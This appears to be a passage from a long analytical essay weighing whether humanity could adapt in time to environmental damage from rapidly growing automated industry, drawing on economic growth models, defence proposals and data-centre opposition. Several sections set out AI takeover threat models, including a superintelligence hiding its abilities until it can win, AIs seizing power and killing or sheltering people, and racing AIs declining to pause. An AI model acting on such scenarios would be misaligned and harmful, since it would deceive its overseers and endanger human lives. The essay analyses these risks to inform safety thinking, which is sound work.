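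The claim about thresholds needs numbers, and these writers provide hardly any. MIRI's statement that the Earth could become uninhabitable within months assumes that the AI is building self-replicating machinery "exponentially quickly". The conclusion may well follow, but showing that it does would require a doubling time and an amount of heat or waste per factory. How far each harm spreads also matters. Lost sunlight would affect everyone at once, and heat would spread through the air and oceans. Lost farmland and local pollution could leave some regions livable for longer, and people could move there if those regions admitted migrants and had food to spare.

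The writers say least about lead times. The closest support is in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which warns that the world would have to handle major challenges much faster than its institutions are designed to. That is a good reason to expect parliaments and planning offices to be slow. But Forethought also thinks superintelligence with the right goals could solve some of these challenges, so its warning doesn't show that people would have to rely on today's institutions or building methods.

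Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that people would never get the chance to adapt. MIRI expects a superintelligence to hide its abilities until it can win decisively, so people would notice the danger late. If they couldn't stop it from building power plants, they probably couldn't build shelters against its wishes either. This reply is strong if the AI is hostile or sees people as rivals. But it makes the rate of environmental change much less important, because people would be just as helpless if the planet took a century to heat up.

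The speed of environmental change matters most when people are still free to adapt and can pay for it, but industry changes the planet before they finish. None of the three scenarios quite matches this. The closest is the version of Critch's story in which countries loosen their rules to avoid falling behind. Before they lose control, their governments could still build shelters, store food and move people. Competition would limit the time they had, and whether most people survived would depend on whether governments finished within it.

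## The view that physical change will stay slow even with advanced AI

Some researchers expect AI to become very capable but to take decades to transform the physical world. If they are right, people will have roughly as much time to adapt as they have with climate change. Computer scientists who hold this view stress how slowly people adopt new technology, while economists stress the limits on what extra machines can produce. These obstacles could delay fast growth, slow it down, or stop it once the economy reaches a certain size, and each would affect adaptation differently.

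### Invention, adoption and diffusion

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and expect its transformative effects to take decades. They distinguish four stages of progress. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as the language models behind chatbots, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is its wider spread as workplaces, habits and laws change to suit it. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a laboratory breakthrough may do little to speed up the later ones.

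Narayanan and Kapoor write about work and policy, but their argument extends easily to land and oceans. A better design for a mining robot doesn't change a landscape until a company buys the robots, an insurer covers them and a government approves the mine.

The newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. It also distinguishes having access to AI from using it. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, less than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. More recently, Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cited a PwC survey in which 14% of workers used generative AI daily and 6% used agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

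These figures are weak evidence about robot factories because they measure how quickly people learn to use a tool. An AI that could do a whole job would require much less of the people around it. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, argues that such AI would spread more like an influx of skilled workers than like cars or trains. Binder thinks slow diffusion would at worst delay fast growth. Nobody knows whether AI that can do people's work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and a few years of diffusion matter little compared with that uncertainty.

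This reply works for obstacles that people overcome once, such as learning to design a factory without workers, but less well for obstacles that return with every expansion. Suppose industry could double every year, and a harm that grows in proportion to it has reached 1% of a habitability threshold. After a single five-year delay, the harm would still reach the threshold in 6.6 years. If permits and grid connections instead added two years to every doubling, it would take 20 years. Diffusion could therefore slow growth as well as delay it, depending on how many of its obstacles recur.

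Narayanan and Kapoor's normal-technology argument is a forecast for the next few decades. Their essay describes a world with much more advanced AI than today's, and they say they don't know what comes after it. They also concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, repeats that condition, but argues that no achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. The normal-technology argument is therefore little help in predicting how quickly fully automated industry would grow if it arrived.

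### Diminishing returns to machines

Economists have studied what would happen after AI could replace most workers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define explosive growth as more than 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate, and put the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth this century at about even. One of their models is:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^*β*

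Here *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, and *K* is the stock of machines, which includes robots and the computers that run AI. The model has no term for human labour because machines do all the work. The exponent *β* determines how much output grows as machines are added. If *β* is 1, doubling the machines doubles output. If it is 0.9, doubling them raises output by only 87%, perhaps because the best land and ore are already in use.

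*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) criticises models of this kind for their sensitivity to the value of *β*. If *β* is even slightly below 1, growth eventually fades, and if it is slightly above 1, output becomes infinite in finite time.

For example, suppose machines initially build enough new machines to add 35% to the stock each year, while 5% of the stock wears out, and technology stays the same. If *β* is 1, the stock grows by 30% a year indefinitely. If *β* is lower, each machine adds less as the stock grows, until new machines only replace those that wear out.

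| *β* | Years until output is 10 times as high | Years until output is 100 times as high | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 22 | Never | Growth stops at 94 times the initial output |
| 0.9 | 10 | 24 | Growth stops at 40 million times the initial output |
| 1 | 8 | 15 | Growth continues at 30% a year |
| 1.1 | 6 | 11 | Output becomes infinite after 31 years |

Lowering *β* from 1 to 0.9 completely changes the long-run result, as the Foundation says, but growth stops only after output has risen 40-million-fold, and by then industry would have transformed the planet. Output still rises tenfold in about ten years, only two years later than when *β* is 1. Whether *β* is far below 1 matters much more for adaptation. At 0.7, the tenfold rise takes 22 years and output never reaches 100 times its initial level. Nobody can measure *β* in a fully automated economy because none exists.

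Erdil and Besiroglu argue that new ideas could make up for a low *β*. More machines and AI researchers would improve technology, though each improvement would be harder to find than the last. They use an estimate from American data that doubling research effort eventually improves technology by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 25%. If *β* is 0.7, doubling the machines raises output by a factor of 1.62. The better technology multiplies that by 1.25, so output slightly more than doubles. On this estimate, growth accelerates whenever *β* is above 0.68.

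The Foundation for American Innovation doubts that the 25% would hold if AI researchers became extremely numerous, and expects it to shrink towards zero without a major breakthrough. This doubt seems reasonable, since the estimate comes from an economy that has never expanded research nearly that fast.

Binder avoids the dispute about ideas by assuming no new technology, so falling research productivity can't slow the growth in the calculation. Using data on what American industries buy from each other, Binder calculates that an automated economy would double about every year just by building more machines and robot workers. But the calculation also assumes that twice as many factories make twice as much, so the result depends on *β* staying close to 1 for several doublings.

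The Foundation also argues that production has to serve consumers in the end. If the owners of machines spent all their income on more machines, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. Binder points out that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Countries and companies might also keep reinvesting to stay ahead of rivals, whether or not consumers wanted more. A lack of consumer demand might eventually stop growth, but probably not before output had risen about tenfold.

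### Tasks that still need people

If machines can do most tasks but not all, the remaining tasks, which economists call weak links, could hold back everything else. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, describe them with a production function that combines the output *Yᵢ* of many tasks:

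*Y* = (Σ *Yᵢ*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When *σ* is below 1, every task is essential. Even if machines produced an infinite amount of every task but one, total output would only equal the output of that last task.

Jones and Tonetti's history of the American economy supports this. They estimate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened, even if machines had improved just as fast. Better machines helped mostly because firms used them for more tasks. The estimate is rough because they relied on ChatGPT to identify which tasks firms had automated each year.

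They then simulate the future. If AI continues the broad pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, a rate that doubles the economy about every 28 years. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes and incomes become infinite around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. The infinity is an artefact of the mathematics, but the result shows that weak links delay explosive growth until AI can do the remaining tasks, rather than ruling it out.

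Critics think that could happen much sooner. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor notes that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario, but predicts at least 30%, expecting automation to come earlier. The economy would double every 5.7 years at 13% and every 2.6 years at 30%. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that the model spreads new ideas across all tasks, whereas companies would aim research at the bottlenecks. The model also leaves out digital workers, which could do some of the bottleneck tasks themselves. Both omissions are real, though Coey admits that suggesting such extensions is much easier than modeling them.

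Binder argues that even permanent weak links would allow a lot of growth. Suppose an economy has 100 workers divided equally among 20 tasks, with five on each. If machines take over 19 of the tasks, all 100 workers can move to the last one. Twenty times as many people then do it, so total output can rise twentyfold before the economy runs short of workers. Binder expects AI to have learned the remaining task by then.

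The twentyfold figure depends on displaced workers being able to do the remaining task. They could probably learn to inspect packages, but most would need years of training to repair the machines that make computer chips. If the remaining task were that specialised, growth could stall well before twentyfold. If AI never learned the task, the ceiling might protect people from some changes. Assuming harm grows in proportion to output, a twentyfold increase in industry would raise a harm from 1% of a habitability threshold to 20%, but would bring one that started at 5% to the threshold.

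The effect of weak links also depends on which tasks need people. Many of the economy's weak links are services, such as childcare, that people may always prefer other people to provide. As factory goods become cheap, these services take up more of total spending and hold back measured economic growth, an effect economists call cost disease. But a shortage of childcare workers wouldn't stop robots from mining ore or building power plants. Forecasts of slow economic growth are therefore weaker evidence of slow physical change than they seem. Weak links would slow physical change only if they were in mining, construction, energy or manufacturing.

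### Rules and institutions

Governments might block fast growth. The Foundation finds it hard to imagine today's institutions surviving even a fraction of the pace in these models, and thinks such growth would require massive violations of property rights. Erdil and Besiroglu also take regulation seriously, but they think stopping explosive growth would generally require lasting coordination between countries, which would have strong incentives to abandon it.

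Binder also argues that incentives would undermine a ban. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in a neighbouring state, which would collect the profits. If the United States gave up the technology and China didn't, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even an agreement between the two would fail unless they could keep robots and AI out of every other country.

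Moving industry would take time, because the new location would first need power, ports and skilled people. How well a national ban protected the country's people would depend on the type of harm. It could keep robot factories off the country's farmland, but it couldn't keep out heat or a toxic gas from factories abroad.

### Late automation and fast change

Someone can expect automation to come late and still expect fast change afterwards. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives 2040 as Ege Erdil's median date for full automation. Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil is less confident than Kokotajlo that AI could keep improving itself for long with a fixed amount of computing power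 and real-world data.

That argument concerns when full automation will arrive, not how fast industry would grow afterwards. Erdil and Besiroglu told Patel in an April 2025 interview that they expected artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do the work people do, to take another three decades, but they still thought explosive growth could follow. If they meant roughly the same thing by artificial general intelligence as by full automation, Erdil's date has moved about 15 years closer in 19 months, which is a reason to be wary of planning around 2040.

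The main objections to fast change differ in a similar way:

| Obstacle | Main effect on fast physical growth |
|---|---|
| Learning to use AI and redesigning workplaces | Starts later |
| Permits and grid connections for every new site | Goes more slowly |
| *β* slightly below 1 | Slows a little at first and stops at an enormous size |
| *β* far below 1 | Goes much more slowly and stops much sooner |
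| Physical tasks that AI can't do yet | Pauses at a ceiling until AI learns them |
| Too few customers | Stops at a higher level of output |
| A ban in one country | Moves elsewhere, perhaps after a delay |
| A lasting worldwide limit | Goes more slowly or never starts |

A later start gives people more time only if they prepare before they see the damage. If full automation arrives in 2040 and industry then doubles every year, a harm that starts at 1% of a habitability threshold crosses it in about 2047. Preparing now would give people about 20 years, but waiting until the harm is obvious would leave them no more time than if automation had arrived in 2027.

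## The view that AI would speed up adaptation as much as damage

Someone can expect automated industry to grow very quickly and still think people could adapt to the environmental changes it causes. Robots that build power plants could also build shelters and greenhouses, and AI that designs factories could also design crops, medicines and ways to clean the air. If so, the time available to adapt, *T*, would get much shorter, but so would the lead time, *L*. The argument depends on protection speeding up about as much as damage does.

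### A century of progress in a decade

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks powerful AI could compress a century of scientific and social progress into five to ten years, cure most diseases and speed up growth in poor countries (*Machines of Loving Grace*, 2024). e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei's Vision* quotes his more specific prediction that biologists would make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

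Faster biological research would produce better medicines and perhaps hardier crops. But protection from heat and hunger consists largely of buildings, farms and pumps, which people have to build as well as design. Amodei also says that sharing the benefits fairly would take deliberate effort. He has since sounded more worried. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he calls it "deeply unclear" whether social, political and technological systems are mature enough for the power AI will bring.

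Forethought also expects a century of technological progress in under a decade, and thinks this would more than double average incomes even before any gains from robots. Richer people tend to spend more on safety, and many would give up a larger share of their income to avoid a catastrophic loss as they got richer. This is a good reason to expect more demand for protection, at least from people whose incomes rise.

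However, Forethought expects what it calls asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up but people and institutions don't. It compares this to living through all the technological change since 1925 while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers would help, but people would still need time to understand their advice, and elections and treaty talks would still follow their usual schedules. Forethought also expects research to speed up less in fields where experiments take a long time, such as drug development. On this view, Amodei's forecast for medicine looks optimistic.

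A town might spend ten years agreeing on a sea wall and finding the money, then five years building it. Robots that work 20 times as fast would cut construction to three months, but the town would still wait more than ten years for the wall.

### How a society adapts to AI

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation to AI as reducing the harm that a given AI capability causes, without changing the capability or who has it. The paper distinguishes three kinds of measure. Avoidance makes a harmful use more difficult or costly, defence stops the use from causing initial harm, and remedy limits the damage that follows.

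Bernardi and colleagues give the examples of election manipulation, cyberattacks and loss of control to AI decision-makers, but their framework also applies to environmental harm. If automated factories gave off a toxic gas, a government could refuse them building sites (avoidance), filter the air in homes (defence), and treat and rehouse people who had breathed the gas (remedy). Refusing the sites would prevent the environmental change, so some of what Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation to AI is not adaptation to that change.

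Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which a society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out, measures how well it worked and starts again. They call the capacity to do this resilience, which the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes to measure. They worry that AI could create problems faster than societies can complete the cycle, especially if some damage is irreversible. Measures to reduce smoking came decades after people widely understood the harm, even though its cause was fairly simple.

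If one cycle takes two years and industry doubles every year, industry is four times as large by the end of the cycle. Filters that engineers sized for the original emissions would then be far too small. Planners could size them for forecast emissions instead, but they would have to persuade someone to pay for four times as much filtering as is currently needed.

### Building defences first

Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is a proposal to develop protective technology before people need it. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls for faster development of technologies that favour protection over destruction, such as air filters, vaccines that local laboratories can make, and secure software. He also wants these technologies to work without a powerful central authority, which might itself be the danger. Solar panels and batteries qualify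 because they make communities less dependent on distant supplies.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin applies the idea to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. In its worse ending, an AI spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Buterin objects that in the scenario the leading AI becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn fields and forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings by then.

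He estimates that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warning of infection by a factor of 3, and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut it by a factor of 18, enough to stop any airborne disease that now exists.

This argument is a good reply to the biological weapons but a weaker one to the factories. Air filters can't replace the harvest from a prairie or cool an overheated planet. The second-strongest AI would have to build indoor farms and cooled housing for billions of people while the strongest took the fields, which would take far more steel and power than filters do.

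Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that a friendly rival AI could block any particular attack, but thinks a rival six months behind would probably lose. Tom Davidson replies in the discussion that a six-month lag seems fine, because physical infrastructure takes years to roll out. Who is right depends on how fast industry grows. If the defenders' industry is six months behind the leader's, it is 71% as large when both double every year, 25% when both double every three months, and less than 2% when both double every month.

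Buterin also sets three conditions. The leading AI must not control everyone's physical security, be able to hack every defence at once, or persuade people that they don't need defences. These conditions concern who holds power, so faster construction alone wouldn't meet them.

The objection Buterin finds most compelling is that superintelligence might arrive in about six years, too soon to build all these defences. In response, he favours making people legally liable for harm that AI causes. If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. So although he advocates building protections faster, he thinks people might also have to slow AI development.

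### Copying a rival's strategy

Paul Christiano gives a more general reason why people might keep up. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, builds on an argument by Jessica Taylor, which runs as follows:

1. An AI that doesn't share people's goals controls 1% of the world's resources, and people control the other 99%.
2. People divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI and equally good AI systems of its own.
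3. Whatever the rival AI does to gain influence, each group does the same for itself.
4. All 100 parties are now in the same position, so each can expect about 1% of the eventual influence, and people keep 99%.

The third step is the strategy-stealing assumption, where "stealing" means copying. The influence people gain by copying has to be flexible, meaning that they can decide later what to use it for. For example, if the rival built factories that built more factories, people could do the same and later switch some of theirs to making shelters.

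This argument implies that people would keep their share of resources, but not that the environment would be protected. If everyone's industry doubles every year for ten years, the rival still owns 1%, but total industry is about 1,000 times as large. People own the other 99% and cause most of the damage. Their share would help them survive only if they used it to build protection or limit the damage.

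Christiano lists 11 ways the assumption could fail:

| Exception | How people could lose influence |
|---|---|
| AI alignment | They can't build capable AI that pursues their goals |
| Value drift | Later generations want different things |
| Other alignment problems | Institutions pursue agendas of their own |
| Human fragility | They need to stay alive, and a rival can threaten what keeps them alive |
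| Persuasion as fragility | A rival changes what they want |
| Asymmetric persuasion | Some goals are easier to talk people into than others |
| Value-sensitive bargaining | A rival threatens to destroy the world unless it gets a larger share |
| Recklessness | A rival takes profitable risks that they won't take |
| Short-term unity | AI systems with clearly defined goals cooperate more easily |
| Simulations | Influence inside simulated worlds may matter, with unclear results |
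| Other preferences | They spend resources on things besides future influence |

Christiano considers alignment the most important of these, but for environmental change, human fragility matters at least as much. An AI that cared only about making paperclips could release a plague or wreck the ecosystems people depend on, and people couldn't threaten it in the same way because machines don't eat or breathe. People would have the same weakness even if nobody threatened them, because engineers could design factories to keep running in humid heat that would kill people.

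Christiano points out that machines have weaknesses too, since they rely on complicated infrastructure. But people who moved into cooled shelters and ate food grown under lamps would rely on the same infrastructure, so they would have the machines' weaknesses as well as their own. He also thinks people could be put into cold storage and revived later, but that this almost certainly won't be necessary and most people would be very unhappy if it were.

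People could also lose their lead because they prefer to spend some of their output on things other than growth. Suppose industry doubles every year if its owners reinvest everything, and grows proportionally more slowly if they reinvest less. If people spend a fifth of their output on protection and consumption while the rival AI reinvests everything, the AI's share of industry rises from 1% to 3% after ten years and 8% after 20. If people spend half, the AI's share reaches 15% after ten years and passes theirs after 16. To keep their lead, people would need protection to be fairly cheap, or they would have to limit the rival's growth.

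In a comment on the post, Wei Dai adds that people might not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano accepts that the assumption isn't strictly true, but considers it close enough to be useful. He also says that a large majority wouldn't have to copy a harmful minority because it could stop the minority instead. In his example, people start with 99% of the world's resources, which makes both copying and stopping the minority look easier than they would be if people had much less.

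### Why protection may be harder than damage

Even if people had the best AI, damage would be a by-product of production, while protection would have to be provided deliberately. A power plant gives off heat whether or not anyone wants it to, but a cooled shelter gets built only if someone orders it and gives up whatever else the robots could have made.

Economic growth makes protection more affordable. If protecting everyone cost five years of the world's current output, the world could not afford it today, but after output had risen tenfold it would cost only half a year's output. By then, however, the damage might also have risen tenfold. People might have to start building protection while it was still expensive and the danger was easy to dismiss.

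Protection also has to reach everyone, while a single event can be enough to cause some kinds of damage. Shelters for 99% of humanity would leave out about 80 million people. If industry created ten separate global hazards and people had a 95% chance of dealing with each, they would have only about a 60% chance of dealing with all ten. This calculation is too pessimistic for most environmental damage, because many people could survive a hazard they failed to deal with, and local pollution doesn't threaten the whole world. It is more realistic for global changes that nobody can quickly reverse.

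Another problem is that people often build defences only after something has gone wrong. They tackled smog, acid rain and ozone loss after the damage had been growing for years. In a reply to Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky asks why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. One missing product is weak evidence, but it shows that people may not build a defence in time even when they have the technology.

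### Stopping damage at its source

People may not need to protect everyone individually if they can stop the damage at its source. Kokotajlo compares this to how societies deal with murder. Giving everyone body armour would be better in principle, but it isn't feasible, so societies catch murderers instead.

Preventing damage could cost much less than adapting to it. Suppose 10,000 factories release a toxic gas, and cleaning each factory's emissions requires $100 million of equipment. Cleaning them all would cost $1 trillion. Giving eight billion people $1,000 air filters would cost $8 trillion, and the gas would still poison crops and livestock. AI could also make prevention cheaper. Forethought suggests that very precise manufacturing could produce devices that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and that industry in space could eventually become much larger than industry on Earth. Waste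 heat is harder to prevent because a factory can't filter it out. Its owners would have to use less energy or move the factory off the planet.

Cleaning up or moving industry would protect everyone, including people who couldn't afford a shelter. But this is prevention rather than adaptation, and it works only if nearly every large polluter takes part. Owners who refused would save money and could expand faster, and Forethought warns that countries with weak environmental rules could gain the same advantage. A treaty could remove that advantage, but treaties can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not make the talks much faster.

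Buterin prefers to protect people directly because a powerful AI could take over a central enforcement system and use it against them. Air filters would keep working if that happened, but a worldwide limit on pollution might not.

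## The view that control over the change matters more than its speed

Whoever directs a very fast build-out decides how long it takes. If shelters for everyone need eight months and new factories would make the outdoors deadly in six, the owner of the factories can delay them by two months. Some writers therefore think that survival depends mainly on who controls automated industry and whether they care enough to wait. Comparing the lead time *L* with the available time *T* is much less informative when the same party sets both.

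### What it would cost to spare people

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, applies this argument to a case in which AI systems have seized effectively all power against their developers' intentions. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that industrial expansion would kill everyone if the AIs had no reason at all to keep people alive. But he thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

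A month's delay is a tiny loss for an AI that plans to use other stars and galaxies. If it expects to gather resources for ten billion years, a month is about one part in 120 billion of that time. Greenblatt estimates the loss at well under a billionth of what the AIs would eventually control, so even a very slight preference for keeping people alive could be enough. That preference might come from training. The AIs might also expect a reward from someone else who cares about people, such as aliens they meet later.

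An AI with only a slight preference for keeping people alive might not preserve anything else. Greenblatt points out that it could boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people in a shelter. It could also scan their brains and run them as software, which might take only a trillionth of its resources. Preserving the Earth would take more than sheltering people, though still probably less than a billionth of its resources. People in the shelter would have survived a change that crossed every habitability threshold, but they would depend on the AI for air and food and could do nothing if it stopped providing them.

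### How likely people are to survive a takeover

Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AIs would be at least slightly motivated to keep people alive, and about an 85% chance that this motivation would be enough. Multiplying the two gives a 72% chance that most people survive the industrial expansion and a 28% chance that they don't. He lowers the 28% to about 25% because the AIs might not want to expand quickly. That 25% includes a 15% chance that everyone dies.

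Industry is one danger in a takeover. The AIs might also kill people to gain or keep power, or want them dead as an end in itself.

| Cause of death, given a takeover | Many people die | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance | 15% chance |
| AIs that want to kill or drastically alter people | 8% chance | 4% chance |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't cause extinction | About 25% of people die on average | 5% chance |
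| All causes together | About 50% of people die on average | 25% chance |

These numbers are guesses, and Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort. In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he first put the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people at 50%, then at about a third, and later at 20%.

The estimate for industry depends mostly on Greenblatt's 85% chance that AIs care about people at least a little. One commenter on the notes puts that chance no higher than 10–15%. Using that figure and keeping Greenblatt's other inputs raises the chance that industry kills a large share of humanity from 28% to about 90%. The argument about the resources needed to spare people barely affects this disagreement, because both sides accept that few would be needed.

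### Whether an AI would pay even a tiny price

Christiano and Soares had argued about the same thing in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*. Christiano guessed that killing people would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Most societies would spend far more than that on things they hardly care about, such as respecting gods they don't believe in. Because minds tend to have messy preferences, Christiano could accept a 50% chance that an AI would care this much about people, but he thought 10% was too low.

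Soares replied that his post was about a completely indifferent AI. He thought an AI was moderately likely to care slightly about something resembling humans, but expected it to build a version it liked better rather than keep the original humans. Yudkowsky adds in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that a billionaire doesn't send $77 to everyone who asks for it.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an AI would accommodate people just because doing so would take few of its resources. It is a weaker answer to Christiano, who also expects AIs to have some concern for people. Billionaires give away much more than $77, but to causes they choose, and nobody knows whether an AI would choose to help people.

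Soares also thinks that an AI that saw people as potential rivals would find it easier to kill them than to watch them all. Another commenter replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, since guarding people would take few more resources than feeding them. If so, a powerful AI could deal with the threat without killing anyone, though a weaker AI that was still unsure of winning might not risk leaving people alive.

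### When slight concern is not enough

Greenblatt lists some exceptions. An AI might not wait if it is so impatient that a month's delay now would lose it far more than a millionth of what it values. Such an AI would also have less reason to seize power, since much of what it wanted would have lost its value by the time it won. It would be more willing to make a deal with people, too. An AI might also make a mistake, or never get around to something it cares about so little.

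The most serious exception seems to be a race between AIs that can't coordinate. Suppose two of them own equal amounts of industry and one stops expanding for a month to build shelters. It ends up about 6% smaller than its rival if industry doubles every year, but half the size if industry doubles every month, and it might then lose a war. Faster growth could also shorten the pause that people need, and Christiano suggests that the pause might last only hours or days on the views that predict the fastest growth. Still, each AI might refuse to stop first even if it wants people to live.

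Governments and companies in such a race could agree to pause together, since none would fall behind. Control here means control over the total amount of industry, so a party that controls only its own share might have very little.

### Resistance also takes time

John Clark Levin, a writer on AI, objected in 2026 that people who saw their habitat failing, with the oceans on course to boil for example, would attack the machines responsible. They would either win while they still could or lose to an AI that then had a strong reason to exterminate them. For billions to die passively, he argued, an AI would have to disarm humanity almost instantly. It would also have to care enough about people to do that without bloodshed, but too little to stop its factories from killing them afterwards.

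Levin therefore expects either few deaths or nearly total extinction, and gives only an 8% chance that AI kills between 1% and 99% of people. He also argues that hospitals, armies and power grids keep losses low until they fail, after which losses can rise enormously. His estimates imply that about 89% of people would die in a takeover, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

Levin is probably right that people would resist if they could, but Greenblatt's estimate for industrial expansion assumes that the AIs already hold effectively all power, so any war would be over before the heat became dangerous. Intermediate losses also seem easier to imagine than Levin suggests. Famine and heat kill many people in some regions and few in others, and an AI that cared only slightly about people might build shelters for only a million of them.

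The objection makes speed important again, because people have to notice the change, agree on its cause, organise and act before the factories are too well defended. A successful attack also gains less time when industry grows quickly. Destroying 90% of the factories sets the industry back by 3.3 doublings, which is more than three years if it doubles every year but only about 100 days if it doubles every month.

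### Losing control slowly

People could also lose control without a takeover or a fight. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, companies and states have less reason to look after them, and people's votes and purchases lose much of their influence.

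As in Critch's stories, competition drives companies to automate, and no AI has to plot against anyone. The companies may use their profits to lobby for laws that favour automation. A government that relies on taxes from automated companies has less to fear from its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human control could become irreversible and end in catastrophe. They also argue that making each AI obey its owner wouldn't prevent this, since every owner might have a good reason to automate a little more.

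On this account a slow change can be as dangerous as a fast one. Let *C* be the time until people lose the power to change course. They need protection in place before they lose that power or the place becomes uninhabitable, whichever happens sooner:

*L* < min(*T*, *C*)

Suppose solar panels and factories would take 60 years to displace most farmland, and people need 20 years to build enough indoor farms. If people lose their say over land and public spending after 15 years, the building programme may stop five years before it is finished. Keeping political power for another ten years would give them time to finish, whereas slowing the loss of farmland so that it took 100 years wouldn't help.

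It isn't clear that *C* would be short. People would keep their votes for a long time even if their labour lost its value, and they could use AI advisers to spot what was happening and push back. Governments funded by oil tend to be less accountable to their citizens than governments funded by taxes. Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, is an exception. Its example is mildly encouraging for countries with strong institutions, though Norway's government still needs Norwegians to run the country.

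### Data centres as a present-day case

Americans' opposition to data centres, the buildings that house the computers behind AI, is some evidence of how well people can slow construction while they still hold power. Opponents worry mostly about electricity bills, water, noise and land, and much less about human extinction.

The opposition grew quickly. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) cites the tracking group Data Center Watch, which counted 396 active opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833 by March 2026. In New Brunswick, New Jersey, the city council stopped a small project less than two weeks after it became public. In July, New York became the first state to pause data centre permits. Its pause applies to centres that draw 50 megawatts or more. By September, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had adopted a pause or a ban, according to Denver7's *Nearly 500 communities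 across the country have paused data centers*. In November, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures and favoured limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

Opponents have stopped some large data center projects. Data Center Watch found that they blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and another 45, worth $68 billion, in the second, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Both totals include projects that are only delayed, and a company that loses one site may build on another.

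Data centre capacity under construction has kept growing despite the pauses. The National's *Democrats' midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026) cites an estimate that it rose by 48% between December and June. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked more than 300 local pauses against the records of individual projects. It concluded that these pauses and New York's would probably delay only three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). Those three total 2.3 gigawatts, while SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts to open in 2027.

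The two sets of figures conflict less than they appear to, because SemiAnalysis counted delays from legal pauses, whereas Data Center Watch also counts projects that companies drop or councils reject. Still, the audit shows why so many pauses have little effect. Most freeze only new applications, so they don't affect projects that already have permits, and many cover places where nobody planned to build. Michigan's 45 pauses affect almost no planned capacity.

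Developers can often avoid a pause, or outlast it:

- In Aurora, Colorado, a company abandoned a 500-megawatt project after months of protest, and the council adopted a pause the same evening. Microsoft had applied to build another data centre hours before the pause took effect, according to OUT FRONT Magazine's *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback* (2026).
- Hill County, Texas, adopted a one-year pause in May and dropped it two weeks later, after a developer sued for $100 million.
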